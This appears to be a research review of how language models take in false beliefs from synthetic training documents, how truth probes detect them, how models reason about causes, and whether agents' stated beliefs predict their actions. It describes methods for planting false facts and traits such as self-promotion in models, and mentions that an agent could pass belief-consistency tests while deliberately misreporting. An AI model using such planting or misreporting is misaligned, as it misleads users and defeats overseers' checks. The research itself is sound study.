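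An instruction to pretend was more effective at preventing belief. The researchers trained a model on conversations that opened by listing the false claims, stating that they were false, and telling the model to pretend they were true. When they removed the instruction for testing, the model did not believe the claims. When they trained on documents instead of conversations, the same instruction fully prevented belief only in the egregious claims. Slocum and colleagues suggest that training on the conversations changed how the model role-plays but not its usual truthful character.

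This explanation fits the idea that a model learns many characters from text. If it learned a joke as something a joker would say, the joke might have little influence on its advice. A label on otherwise serious text might not be enough to keep a false claim separate from the model's advice in this way. Satire falls between the two experiments, because an Onion article often has no warning at the top but jokes throughout, while the labeled documents argued seriously for the false claim.

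The variety of the documents also affected whether the models used what they had learned. The researchers kept the number of documents at 40,000 but changed how many different prompts they used to generate them. At one extreme, all the documents paraphrased the same description. Greater variety hardly affected answers to direct questions, but it made the models much more likely to use the claim in practical tasks and indirect reasoning.

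A viral joke that people copy almost word for word is more like the set of paraphrases. The rice myth appears in news stories, forum threads, repair tips and travel advice, so it is more like the varied set. A model might therefore repeat the joke when asked about it but ignore it when planning, while the myth might influence both its answers and its plans. None of the experiments compared a joke with a myth, so this is a prediction.

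### Looking for truth inside the network

As a model reads a statement, each layer of its network produces a long list of numbers, called activations. A truth probe is a simple classifier that tries to tell from these numbers whether the statement is true. Researchers train it on statements whose truth they already know. If *h* is the list of activations, the probe learns a weight for each number, *w*, and an offset, *b*, so that:

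P(true) = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b))

The probe adds up the weighted activations and converts the total into a probability. If it also works on subjects it wasn't trained on, the activations probably contain some general information about truth. Slocum and colleagues trained their probe on 200 statements that put real things in the right or wrong category, such as calling an airline a company or a plant. They then applied it to pairs of statements about the implanted claims, one true and one false.

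After either prompting or finetuning, the probe usually classified the false statement as true and the true one as false, except for the most egregious claims. Prompted beliefs produced this result even though they did not hold up in conversation, so a probe result alone can't establish that a belief is deep. The probe may partly detect what the model is treating as true in the current conversation.

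In a stricter test, the researchers looked for any difference between implanted falsehoods and genuine knowledge. They implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in Llama 3.1 8B and also included 20 topics they had not trained it on. They trained a probe on 59 of the 60 topics, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each topic. Including implanted truths made it harder for the probe to succeed just by recognizing material from synthetic documents. The probe still identified most of the false claims, but it missed all those about events too recent for the model's original training text, and three of the five about earlier events.

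The probe may be able to identify a claim even if the model believes it. The synthetic documents used words such as "surprising" more often than ordinary web pages did, and the probe relied partly on whether something seemed normal or unusual. The probe also responded to a feature associated with impossible hypotheticals, such as a snail crawling around the moon. The model may have represented some implanted claims a little like such hypotheticals, even when it used those claims in its answers.

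*Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* looked for signs of disbelief in the middle layers of Qwen3-8B. It converted the activations there into the words they pointed toward, and counted how many of the top ten were words such as "false", "wrong" or "myth". The original model averaged 0.534 such words just after reading a false claim, compared with 0.007 after a true one. Models trained on a false claim averaged 0.006 after reading that claim, and 0.324 after reading claims implanted in other models. Training therefore removed this sign of disbelief for the implanted claim and weakened it somewhat for other false claims.

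### Hogwarts and the Ondari River

That weakening raises the question of whether learning one falsehood makes a model more credulous in general. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* describes a test with a prompt of the form "Is Hogwarts real or fictional? It is". The researchers compared the probabilities of the two possible next words:

p(entity) = P("real") / (P("real") + P("fictional"))

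They averaged the result over several wordings and matched each fictional thing with a real one of the same type. One set of fictional things was famous, such as Hogwarts and Darth Vader, and the other was invented for the test, such as the Ondari River and a mineral called orrenite. Separation is the average for the real things minus the average for the fictional ones, so a perfect score is 1.

The table compares the original model with the average of 25 copies, each trained on documents about one false claim.

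| Fictional things | Separation before | Separation after | Probability of being real before | Probability of being real after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Famous fiction | 0.992 | 0.925 | 0.002 | 0.063 |
| Invented for the test | 0.938 | 0.620 | 0.008 | 0.343 |

The models became worse at separating real things from fictional ones because they grew more willing to accept the fictional ones, while their confidence in real things held steady. The effect was weaker for famous fiction, probably because so many texts identify it as fiction. A model's only reason to doubt the fictional Ondari River is that the name is unfamiliar. Synthetic documents often mention nonexistent people and institutions as if they were real, which may teach a model that unfamiliar names are likely to be real. If so, training on pages like those about bixonimania, the invented eyelid disease, could also make a model more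 willing to accept other invented things.

Well-known facts were less resistant to training in another set of experiments. In *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-14B on synthetic documents describing unusual behaviors they wanted it to adopt, such as self-promotion. Although the documents were about neither Harry Potter nor the Tyrell Corporation, a company in *Blade Runner*, the model afterwards gave Harry Potter a 55% chance of being real, up from 1%, and the Tyrell Corporation 53%, up from 3%. The researchers call this "reality drift".

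The training recipe probably explains some of the difference. When Nutter and colleagues put a tag at the start of each document, as in the cake experiments, the average probability the model gave to famous fiction being real fell from 51.7% to 25.7%. The tag also weakened the behavior they were trying to teach. Truth probes on the model's activations gave a different picture of the drift, with real and made-up things moving closer together mainly because the *real* ones began to look less real. The model's answers and its activations may therefore reflect partly different things.

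Fictional statements also affect models, but less than unfamiliar made-up ones do. In *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) tested 21 open models on statements about cities, medicines and the meanings of words. They asked each model whether a true statement was true, false or neither, sometimes after showing it 100 other statements. Some of these came from well-known fiction, such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean." Others used made-up names, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates."

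They then measured how many true statements a model had accepted before but no longer accepted:

Retraction rate = accepted statements later rejected / all statements accepted at first

For cities, the median retraction rate was 27% after fictional statements and just over 50% after statements with made-up names. For word meanings, it was 34% after fiction and 49% or 67% after made-up words, depending on how the researchers constructed them. The researchers also counted an answer of "neither true nor false" as a retraction. A hundred lines about places that don't exist might encourage that answer without changing what the model believes about real cities.

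Dies and colleagues also retrained a truth probe with either the fictional or the made-up statements labeled as true. The retraction rate stayed below 2% for cities, 4% for medicines and 8% for word meanings. The activations for true statements were evidently distinct enough that relabeling the others hardly moved the probe's boundary. The large changes in the models' answers therefore probably came from the text in the prompt, not from a failure to represent the difference between true statements and the others.

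Even a perfect ability to tell real things from fictional ones wouldn't expose the rice myth, in which everything is real.

### From a training run to the open web

A well-known myth probably appears in enough documents for a model to learn it as models learned the implanted beliefs in these experiments. Those beliefs usually emerged after 2,000 to 10,000 synthetic documents. But the synthetic documents made up half of the training mixture, while pages recommending rice for wet phones are a tiny share of the web, so a model reads an enormous amount of other text between them during pretraining.

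The order of training also differs from the usual one, in which a model encounters myths in pretraining and post-training then corrects some of them. Slocum and colleagues added their claims to a finished assistant, with no later training to correct them. Nutter and colleagues partly addressed this by training an earlier, pre-assistant version of a model on the documents. They then added the resulting changes to the finished assistant's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. This takes much less computation than repeating post-training.

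For five false claims, belief scored 82 out of 100 after this procedure, compared with 93 after training the assistant directly. The procedure also avoided 73% of the increase in credulity about made-up things. Much of that credulity may therefore come from adding documents to a finished assistant, whereas the false beliefs depend less on when the model is trained on the documents. However, the documents were concentrated in one training run, and the assistant's post-training could not adapt to the particular claims.

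The largest difference is probably that the synthetic documents all agree, while the web contains both advice to put phones in rice and articles explaining why not to. Since consistency mattered so much in the experiments, they may overstate how firmly a model would believe a widely debunked myth. They could understate belief in an obscure one, because the synthetic documents contradicted everything the model had already learned about baking at 350°F, and much less training data would contradict a false household tip that nobody has corrected.

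## Experiments on superstition and false causes

The models in the training experiments got their false beliefs from documents, but people can also form false causal beliefs from their own observations. *Causal illusions in children when the outcome is frequent* describes a soccer fan who watches every match from the same armchair because she thinks it helps her team. The team usually wins, so she usually sees it win from that chair. *Illusions of causality* (Matute, Blanco and colleagues, 2015) defines an illusion of causality as the belief that one event causes another when the two are unrelated, and links such illusions to superstition and pseudoscience. If language models are prone to the same illusion, an agent could form new superstitions as well as repeat those in its training text.

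### Forty recoveries in each group

Psychologists study these illusions by showing people a possible cause and an effect that have no contingency, meaning that the effect is equally common with and without the cause. The usual measure is:

ΔP = P(effect | cause) − P(effect | no cause)

Suppose 100 patients take a pill and 40 recover, while another 100 don't take it and 40 of them recover too.

ΔP = 40/100 − 40/100 = 0

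Someone who looks only at the first group sees 40 successes, but judging by the second group, about 40 would probably have recovered anyway. ΔP describes what was observed, so it can mislead when the groups differ in other ways. In the earlier invented figures for wet phones, it was 0.20 although rice did nothing. According to *Implementation and Assessment of an Intervention to Debias Adolescents against Causal Illusions*, when ΔP is zero, people are more likely to see a causal link if the effect is common, and even more likely if the supposed cause is common too.

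Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Show Biases in Causal Learning?*, gave this task to GPT-4o-Mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. A typical prompt cast the model as a doctor treating a rare disorder called Drizzlemorn with an experimental medicine called Glimber. It then listed 20 to 100 patients, with whether each took the medicine and whether each recovered. The model had to rate the medicine's effectiveness from 0 to 100 without explaining its answer. The 1,000 lists all had a ΔP of zero and covered 100 pairs of treatments and illnesses. Some pairs had invented names, some had placeholders such as "Disease X", and others were real, such as acupuncture for back pain or paracetamol for fever.

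An earlier version of the study, by Carro, Gauna Selasco and colleagues (2024), also tested 100 superstitions. Each prompt stated a belief, such as that breaking a mirror brings seven years of bad luck, and added statements from two fictional believers. In the first, the supposed effect came before the cause, as it would if the bad luck had started a week before the mirror broke. The second mentioned a more plausible cause. The model then rated how likely the outcome was, given the supposed cause. The table shows the average ratings and how often each model answered zero, which the researchers counted as correct in both tests.

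| Model | Average rating of treatments | Zeros | Average rating of superstitions | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-Mini | 75.7 | 0% | 57.0 | 1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 40.5 | 4.6% | 27.3 | 3% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 33.1 | 20.5% | 13.7 | 8% |

### Belief or wording?

These ratings may overstate belief in false causes, because a rating scale can be a poor way to measure belief. In *Unidirectional rating scales overestimate the illusory causation phenomenon*, Ng, Lee and Lovibond found that scales running only from "no effect" upwards exaggerate causal illusions in people. On such a scale, someone who is unsure can err only towards seeing an effect. Some of the illusion was real, but Ng and colleagues recommend scales that also let people answer that the supposed cause prevents the effect.

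The scale given to the models also had no option for saying that the records didn't settle the question. Zero meant "non-effective", 50 meant "quite effective" and 100 meant "totally effective". An uncertain model might well choose 50 because it was the middle of the scale, despite its label, and the median answer from both Claude and Gemini was 50. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that models may avoid extreme answers.

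The one patient list printed in full suggests another explanation. Of its 32 patients, 26 took the medicine, and 13 of those recovered. Of the six who didn't take it, three recovered. A model that reported the recovery rate among treated patients would therefore also answer 50. That would be a real causal illusion, because it ignores the untreated patients, but it would produce the same rating as a noncommittal answer. The first 13 patients listed also all took the medicine and recovered, which might make the medicine look better than it is.

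A more serious gap is that the medicine made no difference in any of the lists (ΔP was always zero), so the study can't show whether the ratings depended on the evidence at all. GPT-4o-Mini might have rated an effective drug 76 too. The study also had no human participants, so it can't show whether models are more prone to the illusion than people. The prompts allowed only a number as the answer, so the models couldn't tally the patients in writing first, as a newer reasoning model could.

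The superstition ratings are harder to interpret. They cover only the first term of ΔP, the probability of the outcome given the cause. People have bad luck whether or not they break mirrors, so a reader with no superstitions could still give a rating above zero. A fairer test would also collect ratings of how likely the outcome was without the cause, and subtract them.

The 2024 version included one test that didn't use a rating scale. The models wrote headlines for 1,000 research abstracts about meaningless correlations, such as one between clean air in a Hawaiian town and interest in avocado toast. When they wrote as journalists, 35.4% of GPT-4o-Mini's headlines claimed or suggested that one thing caused the other, compared with 28.9% of Gemini's and 17.5% of Claude's. Carro and colleagues cite a figure of 22% for press releases written by people. The headline test avoids the problem with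 ratings, but headlines often exaggerate, so the models may have been imitating the genre without believing the claim.

### Finding the blickets

In a different kind of experiment, the model collects its own evidence and its answers are either right or wrong. Psychologists have long shown children a machine that lights up when certain objects, called blickets, are placed on it, and asked them to work out which objects are blickets. In *Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases*, GX-Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) turned this task into a text game. A model could put objects on the machine or take them off, one at a time, for up to 32 steps. It then answered whether each object was a blicket.

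Two of the four or eight objects were blickets, and the machine followed one of two rules. Under the "any" rule, one blicket was enough to turn on the light. Under the "all" rule, both had to be on the machine together. With *N* objects, there are 2^N possible sets of blickets and two rules, which makes 2^(N+1) hypotheses: 32 for four objects and 512 for eight. A good test eliminates many of them. The researchers measured this as:

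Information gain = log₂(hypotheses before the test / hypotheses after it)

A test that halves the number of hypotheses gains one bit of information. A simple program that always chose the test with the highest expected gain solved every puzzle under both rules. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and the other models did worse under the "all" rule, especially with eight objects. Poor experiments were part of the reason, since every model did better when given the program's test results instead of GPT-4o's. Even with the program's results, only DeepSeek-R1 came close to a perfect score, so most of the models also drew the wrong conclusions from good evidence.

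DeepSeek-R1 made one such error when reviewing a game in which objects 5 and 7 were the blickets and both were needed to turn on the light. The player had added objects to the machine one by one, and the light came on with object 7 and went off when object 7 was removed. DeepSeek-R1 concluded that object 7 was enough by itself and that object 5 did nothing, although object 5 had been on the machine the whole time. In another game, GPT-4o reached the same kind of conclusion from a false claim that one object had turned on the light alone.

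These mistakes about causes differ from superstition because the models overlooked something necessary, whereas the fan in the armchair credits something that does nothing. A similar mistake in household advice would be to learn that two measures work together and then recommend only the more noticeable one.

### Adults, children and newer models

GX-Chen and colleagues also repeated an experiment psychologists had run on people. Participants first see evidence that the machine follows one of the two rules, then watch it respond to new objects. Object A does nothing alone, but the light comes on when A and C are together. Nobody tries C alone. If the machine follows the "all" rule, A is a blicket, and if it follows the "any" rule, only C is. Four-year-olds who had seen evidence for the "all" rule usually applied it to the new objects. Adults tended to favor the "any" rule whichever evidence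 they had seen, and so did most of the models.

The researchers suggest that models may have picked up this habit from text written by adults, though they didn't test that, and they warn that similar answers don't imply similar thinking. They also found a way to reduce the bias. Before experimenting, the model writes many different hypotheses as short computer programs, such as one in which the light needs both object 0 and object 7. Software removes duplicates and gives the remaining hypotheses equal weight, so unusual rules initially count as much as familiar ones. The model then picks the tests that should eliminate the most hypotheses, and the software deletes those that the results contradict. With enough hypotheses at the start, the model did as well under the "all" rule as under the "any" rule.

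The comparison with adults now needs some qualification because, as Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, adults had done badly in experiments where they could only watch. In their study of "all" puzzles with four objects, 69% of the adults who ran their own tests identified exactly the right objects, compared with 45% of those who watched someone else's. The table shows how many people and models found both the right objects and the right rule when they chose their own tests.

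| Participant | "Any" puzzles solved | "All" puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 48 of 51 | 34 of 51 |
| GPT-5 | 24 of 24 | 22 of 24 |
| GPT-5 mini | 23 of 24 | 15 of 24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19 of 24 | 10 of 24 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 24 of 24 | 8 of 24 |
| o4-mini | 18 of 24 | 6 of 24 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 11 of 24 | 1 of 24 |

All the models solved fewer "all" puzzles than puzzles of the other kind, but for GPT-5 the difference was only two puzzles, and it did better than the average adult. In *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning*, Alderete, Benthall and colleagues (2026) report that agents built on Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved every standard puzzle of both kinds. The agents' instructions named the two possible rules at the start, which alone may have removed the bias. When the right objects turned on the light only 70% of the time, the agents solved 73% to 77% of the puzzles. Everyday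 remedies are more like this version, because hardly any work every time.

### Superstitions an agent writes down

The most direct evidence of false beliefs that agents form themselves comes from an experiment that assigned them no task. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) placed 13 copies of a Claude Opus 4.7 agent on a simulated island with some blocks, a rock and a ring. Each copy spent 30 hours there. Its session restarted every hour, so it could carry knowledge forward only by writing notes in its files.

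One agent wrongly recorded in its notes that placing blocks was an unreliable way to stack them and that it should throw them instead. When the researchers later asked the agents to build the tallest tower they could, this one was among the weakest builders. The researchers then erased every mention of the belief from the notes of a copy of the agent. Over five one-hour runs, the copy built significantly taller towers than the original, so the false belief had evidently been affecting what the agent did.

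Another agent noticed that the ring seemed to fly farther than other objects and attributed this to the ring's stable shape in the air. The simulation has no aerodynamics, and the agent's measurements weren't comparable. The agents sometimes corrected themselves. One had recorded as fact that the rock could not be placed, but later placed it by trying a greater height.

False notes that something doesn't work may be especially persistent, because an agent that believes them has little reason to try it again. Belief in a useless remedy could persist in a similar way, since an agent that put every wet phone in rice would see many recover and never find out how phones do without it.

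### When two causes share an effect

Another group of experiments tests reasoning about causes that the model already knows. Suppose a phone is dead, and the cause could be water damage or a worn-out battery. Finding that the battery is worn out should make water damage less likely, because the battery already explains the problem. Psychologists call this explaining away, and people tend to do too little of it.

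Some invented numbers show how large the effect can be. Half of the phones that come into a repair shop have been wet, and half have a worn-out battery, independently of each other. Either problem is enough to kill a phone 80% of the time, and unknown faults kill 10%. In a standard model called a noisy-OR, the phone works only if every possible cause fails to kill it, so:

P(dead | wet, good battery) = 1 − 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.82

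P(dead | wet, worn battery) = 1 − 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.964

A dry phone is dead 10% of the time with a good battery and 82% of the time with a worn one. Since half of the phones have been wet, it follows that:

P(wet | dead, good battery) = 0.82 / (0.82 + 0.10) ≈ 0.89

P(wet | dead, worn battery) = 0.964 / (0.964 + 0.82) ≈ 0.54

The difference of 0.35 is the amount of explaining away. In *Are LLMs Biased Like Humans?*, Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026) compared more than 20 models with 48 university students on problems of this form about the economy, society and the weather. The problems stated which causes had which effects but gave no probabilities, so no single number was correct, and the researchers looked at how each answer changed with the evidence.

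Most models did more explaining away than the students. *Causal Strengths and Leaky Beliefs* (Dettki, 2025), a shorter report on the same project, gives the students a score of 0.09, which 24 of 30 models and model settings exceeded. The students also tended to treat one cause as evidence for the other even when they knew nothing about the effect, although the instructions described the causes as independent. Most models avoided this error. *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?* (2025), an earlier comparison of four models, found explaining away in GPT-4o and Claude 3 but not in GPT-3.5 or Gemini Pro.

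Step-by-step reasoning mostly helped models that had room to improve. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's correlation with the students' answers rose from about 0.34 to 0.85, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's was already about 0.85 when it answered immediately and hardly changed. Reasoning also made many models less sensitive to irrelevant sentences in the prompt, but it slightly reduced explaining away in some models that had been doing well, including GPT-4o.

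Models don't inherit every human bias from human text. They resembled adults when they had to discover a rule, but when told what causes what, most showed less of these two biases than the students did. Dettki and colleagues found that most models also relied more heavily on the stated causes, while the students allowed more for causes nobody had mentioned. That could be a weakness if one of the stated causes was a myth, because a model that accepted "rice dries out phones" as a premise might reason competently from it and still make a bad plan.

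### Why a good learner can still repeat a myth

A model can learn a myth from text and repeat it without having any bias in how it learns causes, as the models trained on false baking advice did. People's causal illusions may still partly explain why the myth is in the text, since the testimonials for drying wet phones in rice come from owners who had no untreated phone for comparison.

Most of the experiments in this section deliberately exclude folk beliefs that models could have learned from text. In one text game, for example, models identify which numbered objects are "blickets", a made-up category with no folklore about it. The experiment on medical treatments did include familiar remedies, but the models rated invented and unnamed treatments at least as highly, so a remedy's reputation probably didn't cause the high ratings.

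These tests don't examine what happens when new evidence conflicts with a familiar belief. A model might see records in which wet phones recovered equally often with and without rice, yet still recommend rice because it had read that advice so often. *Failure Modes of LLMs for Causal Reasoning on Narratives* gives some reason to expect this. It found that models often relied on remembered knowledge, or on the order of events, instead of the causal information in the text. Simple changes to how the task was presented made their reasoning more reliable.

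*Individual differences in the evolution of causal illusions* describes a short workshop that taught teenagers to consider how often an outcome occurs without its supposed cause. The teenagers later showed weaker causal illusions, apparently in part because they tried the supposed cause less often and so saw more of what happened without it. An agent could do the same on a simulated island, where a failed test uses up a few blocks. An agent helping someone with one wet phone can't make this comparison, so its plan depends on what it has read and whether it looks for tests that others have run.

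## Do agents act on the beliefs they state?

An agent's correct answer about whether rice fixes a wet phone helps someone decide whether to trust the agent only if such answers predict what it does. Researchers have tested whether stated beliefs predict actions for other kinds of belief, such as whether a patient is ill, and their results vary widely.

### Betting against a forecast

People have long used bets to check whether others mean what they say. *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough* (Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues, 2025) tried this on seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The paper first checked whether the models knew how to bet. Suppose a prediction market puts the chance that a fair coin lands heads at 25%, which makes heads a bargain. A model with $100 should stake all of it on heads to maximize expected winnings, but only a third if each extra dollar matters less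 (logarithmic utility). GPT-4o and both Gemini models got every bet exactly right, and all the others except Gemma 2 at least chose the right side.

The main test used questions that opened on Metaculus, a forecasting site, after the models' training data ended. One asked whether OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic would have revenue of at least $100 billion in 2027. Each model gave a forecast, and was then shown the market's odds and told to bet in line with its beliefs. Each model bet on the side its forecast favored at most 79% of the time, and the GPT models bet against their forecasts more often than not. With logarithmic utility, most models' bets were further from the best bet than staking nothing would have been. Each model's choice of side hardly changed between logarithmic utility and the other kind tested, so the bets weren't random.

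Learning from the market's odds would normally move a model's forecast towards the market but not past it, so the model should bet less rather than switch sides. Some of the inconsistency may come from poor betting, which is harder to rule out. If a model thinks an event is 60% likely and the market's odds imply 80%, it should bet against the event, even though it expects the event to happen. A model that always backed the more likely outcome would get this wrong, and the coin test couldn't reveal the habit because both sides of a fair coin are equally likely.

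In one of the study's two other tests, which didn't involve bets, models answered trivia questions, such as which drink Pope Clement VIII recognized as Christian in 1592. They were allowed to use a search tool, which always gave the right answer, only when they were unsure. Pal and colleagues scored each model from −1 to +1, where +1 means that it always searched more as its confidence fell. Most scores were positive but well below +1, and Mistral's stated confidence had almost no relation to whether it searched.

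In the other test, a user told the model that its answer was wrong. A consistent model would keep its high-confidence answers and give up its low-confidence ones. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini were the most consistent, while the Gemini models did no better than the small open models. When the researchers had the open models include a confidence percentage in their first answer, the models' later behavior became more consistent with their confidence.

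A model is well calibrated if the claims it gives a 70% chance turn out to be true about 70% of the time. Developers often measure calibration, but in these tests it correlated only weakly with consistency (0.17 on average). *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) describes a similar problem, in which models gave useful estimates of their own uncertainty but kept answering when the penalty for a wrong answer was high. They would have lost less by following a simple rule based on their stated confidence.

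Stated confidence matched models' actions better in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026). Four models answered questions, reported their confidence in each answer, and then decided whether to give it to a user or abstain. Their confidence was more closely related to that decision than to whether the answer was right.

### Two conditions that don't depend on the agent's goals

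Pal and colleagues told the models what to maximize and judged their bets by that goal. A model that also disliked risk might turn down a good bet without having misreported its belief. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, looked for tests that work whatever the agent wants. They assumed only that the agent tends to choose actions it expects to turn out better, with some randomness. From this they derived two conditions that its stated beliefs must meet, which can be called sufficiency and monotonicity.

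Suppose an agent works at the counter of a phone repair shop. It reads a description of each phone and states the probability that the phone has water inside. In a separate conversation, it reads the same description and either puts the phone in rice or hands it back. Keeping the conversations separate prevents the stated number from influencing the choice.

Sufficiency means that once we know the stated belief, the action tells us nothing more about the truth. Let *p* be the stated probability, *a* the action, and θ the truth, which is 1 if the phone is wet inside and 0 if it is dry. Then:

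P(θ = 1 | p, a) = P(θ = 1 | p)

Suppose the agent gives each of 100 phones a 40% chance of being wet, and 40 of them are wet. It puts 50 in rice and hands back the other 50. If 20 phones in each group are wet, the condition holds, because the share is 40% in both. If 30 of the phones in rice are wet and only 10 of the others are, the condition fails, and the agent must have picked up something in the descriptions that its 40% estimate left out.

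Monotonicity means that as the stated probability rises, the agent's choices shift towards actions that are worth more if θ is 1. Let u(a, θ) be the value the agent places on an action when the truth is θ, and let d(a) be the difference u(a, 1) − u(a, 0). Let q(a | p) be how often the agent takes that action when it states *p*. Then for any *p* lower than *p′*:

Σₐ q(a | p) × d(a) ≤ Σₐ q(a | p′) × d(a)

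Suppose the agent values putting a wet phone in rice at 5 points, putting a dry phone in rice at −1, and handing the phone back at 0 whether it is wet or dry. The difference *d*, the wet value minus the dry value, is then 6 for rice and 0 for handing the phone back.

| Stated chance of water | Share of phones put in rice | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 0.6 |
| 40% | 50% | 3.0 |
| 80% | 90% | 5.4 |

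The agent passes because the sums rise. If it had put only 30% of the last group in rice, the last sum would have been 1.8 and the agent would have failed.

Researchers don't need to know the agent's values to run this test. The choices pass if *any* set of values, except one that makes every *d* the same, would make the sums rise. With two actions, the agent only has to choose one of them steadily more often as the stated probability rises.

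An agent needs to pass both tests. One that chose its numbers and actions at random would still meet the sufficiency condition, because its actions would carry no information about the phones. An agent that passes both behaves like some roughly rational decision maker who holds the stated belief. As Yamin and colleagues point out, this doesn't prove that the agent holds that belief, and a sophisticated agent could pass while deliberately misreporting. Passing also doesn't show that changing the belief would change the action.

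### Results from medical diagnosis

Yamin and colleagues applied the tests to four tasks, on heart disease, diabetes, fever in children and crying in children. The first two used data from real patients, and the other two used probability models built by a specialist. Each task had 200 cases. For each case, a language model estimated the probability of a condition and, separately, diagnosed the condition, ruled it out or declined to decide.

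The researchers measured failures of sufficiency by training one program to predict the true diagnosis from the model's stated probability, and another to predict it using both that probability and the model's action. The table shows how much adding the action reduced the prediction error, averaged over the four tasks. The last column counts the tasks in which the model clearly passed the monotonicity test.

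| Model | Reduction in error from knowing the action | Tasks with clear monotonicity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 4.9% | 2 of 4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | 3 of 4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 6.2% | 2 of 4 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 15.2% | 2 of 4 |

A separate statistical test found extra information in the actions for all 16 model-task pairs, so no model fully met the sufficiency condition. The failures were usually small for GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, but their size depended on the disease. For heart disease, knowing the action reduced the error by 10% to 22%, depending on the model. For diabetes, it reduced the error by about 30% for Llama and by less than 1% for the others.

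The models did better on monotonicity. Only one pair, Llama on the fever task, clearly violated it. Six others were borderline, and the rest clearly passed.

A model can fail the sufficiency test even when its actions are consistent with its beliefs. Suppose its belief about a patient is steady, but the probability it states varies a little between conversations. Its action then gives a second, independent clue to the belief, and therefore to the patient's condition. This may explain part of Llama's result, since its stated probabilities changed much more than the other models' did when the researchers reworded the question.

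### One belief behind sixteen answers

*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) allows for this kind of noise by treating a belief as a hidden number and each of the model's answers as an imperfect sign of it. If the model acts as though it has a belief, that one number should predict all its answers about a case.

They tested nine models in three domains, with 500 cases in each:

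- **Kidney disease:** whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, judging by data from a US health survey.
- **Werewolf:** whether a certain player in this game of hidden roles is secretly a werewolf, judging by a transcript.
- **Social science:** which of two versions of a survey experiment produced the higher average result.

For each case, a model gave 16 outputs in response to separate prompts. Three were estimates of how likely something was, and 13 were yes-or-no decisions. One decision was a plain choice, such as whether to screen the patient, and the other 12 came with stated stakes. For example, a bet might win *r* points if the player is a werewolf and lose one point otherwise. On average, it pays to accept if the probability *p* is high enough:

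p × r > (1 − p) × 1, which means p > 1 / (r + 1)

If *r* is 2, the model should accept when it thinks the chance is above 1/3. Another prompt stated that threshold directly, and a third prompt said that missing a werewolf was twice as bad as voting out an innocent player. A model that followed the stated stakes would make the same choice in all three.

Smolin and Wilder call the hidden belief *z*, a number between 0 and 1. They assume that the model's stated probability equals *z* on average, and that each decision *j* follows this rule:

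log[P(yes) / P(no)] = αⱼ + βⱼ × log[z / (1 − z)], with βⱼ > 0

Here α sets the model's overall tendency to answer yes, and β sets how strongly its choice depends on the belief. Both are the same for every case in a domain, so only *z* can explain why the model would screen one patient and not another. The researchers fitted these parameters on some of the cases. For new cases, they inferred *z* from the three estimates and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then inferred *z* from the decisions and used it to predict the estimates.

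They scored the predictions by concordance, the share of pairs of cases that the predictions rank in the right order. Guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect ranking 1. The strongest models scored between 0.8 and 0.95, and weaker ones scored much lower. Adding a second hidden number made almost no difference. For the best models, just asking for a probability worked nearly as well as the full method. The stated probability alone gave over 90% of the predictive power (above chance) of all the other answers combined.

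Weaker models' choices often depended on how a prompt described the stakes. For example, many needed a higher probability to accept a bet than to make an equivalent choice that wasn't called a bet. This effect largely disappeared in the strongest models.

Another experiment suggests why answers from separate conversations can disagree. Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2 each reasoned about the same case several times and stated several probabilities after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in those probabilities came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. The probabilities generally predicted the models' decisions better when both followed the same reasoning. Questioning the same model in a new chat may therefore miss what an agent has come to believe partway through a job.

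### Walking into a wall

*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found larger gaps between belief and action in an agent moving through a maze. The agent was gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, and the maze was a nine-by-nine grid drawn in text. The agent had to collect a key, pass through a locked door and reach a goal. At every step it saw the whole grid, reasoned, and chose one of four directions. The researchers analyzed 3,194 of these decisions.

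Their main measure doesn't use what the model said. Instead, they trained probes to estimate from its activations where it took itself to be, whether it had the key and whether the door was open. From its moves, they inferred how much it valued being in each state. The belief–action gap is the value the agent gives up by not making the best move, given its estimated belief. Let q(s) be the estimated probability of state *s*, and let g(s, a) be the inferred value of the state that move *a* leads to from there. Then:

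V(a) = Σₛ q(s) × g(s, a)

Gap = highest V of any move − V of the chosen move

For example, suppose the probes give an 80% chance that the model believes it is in one cell and a 20% chance that it believes it is in another. Moving up is worth 1 from the first cell and 0 from the second, so V is 0.8. Moving right is worth 0.5 from either cell, so the gap is 0.3 if the agent moves right.

The average gap was 0.467 when the model had to choose before reasoning and 0.268 when it chose after reasoning. But the probes became less accurate after reasoning. In states they hadn't been trained on, their top prediction was within one cell of the true position 95.5% of the time before reasoning and 60.8% afterwards. Okcu and colleagues conclude that reasoning can make actions more consistent with beliefs without making the beliefs more precise.

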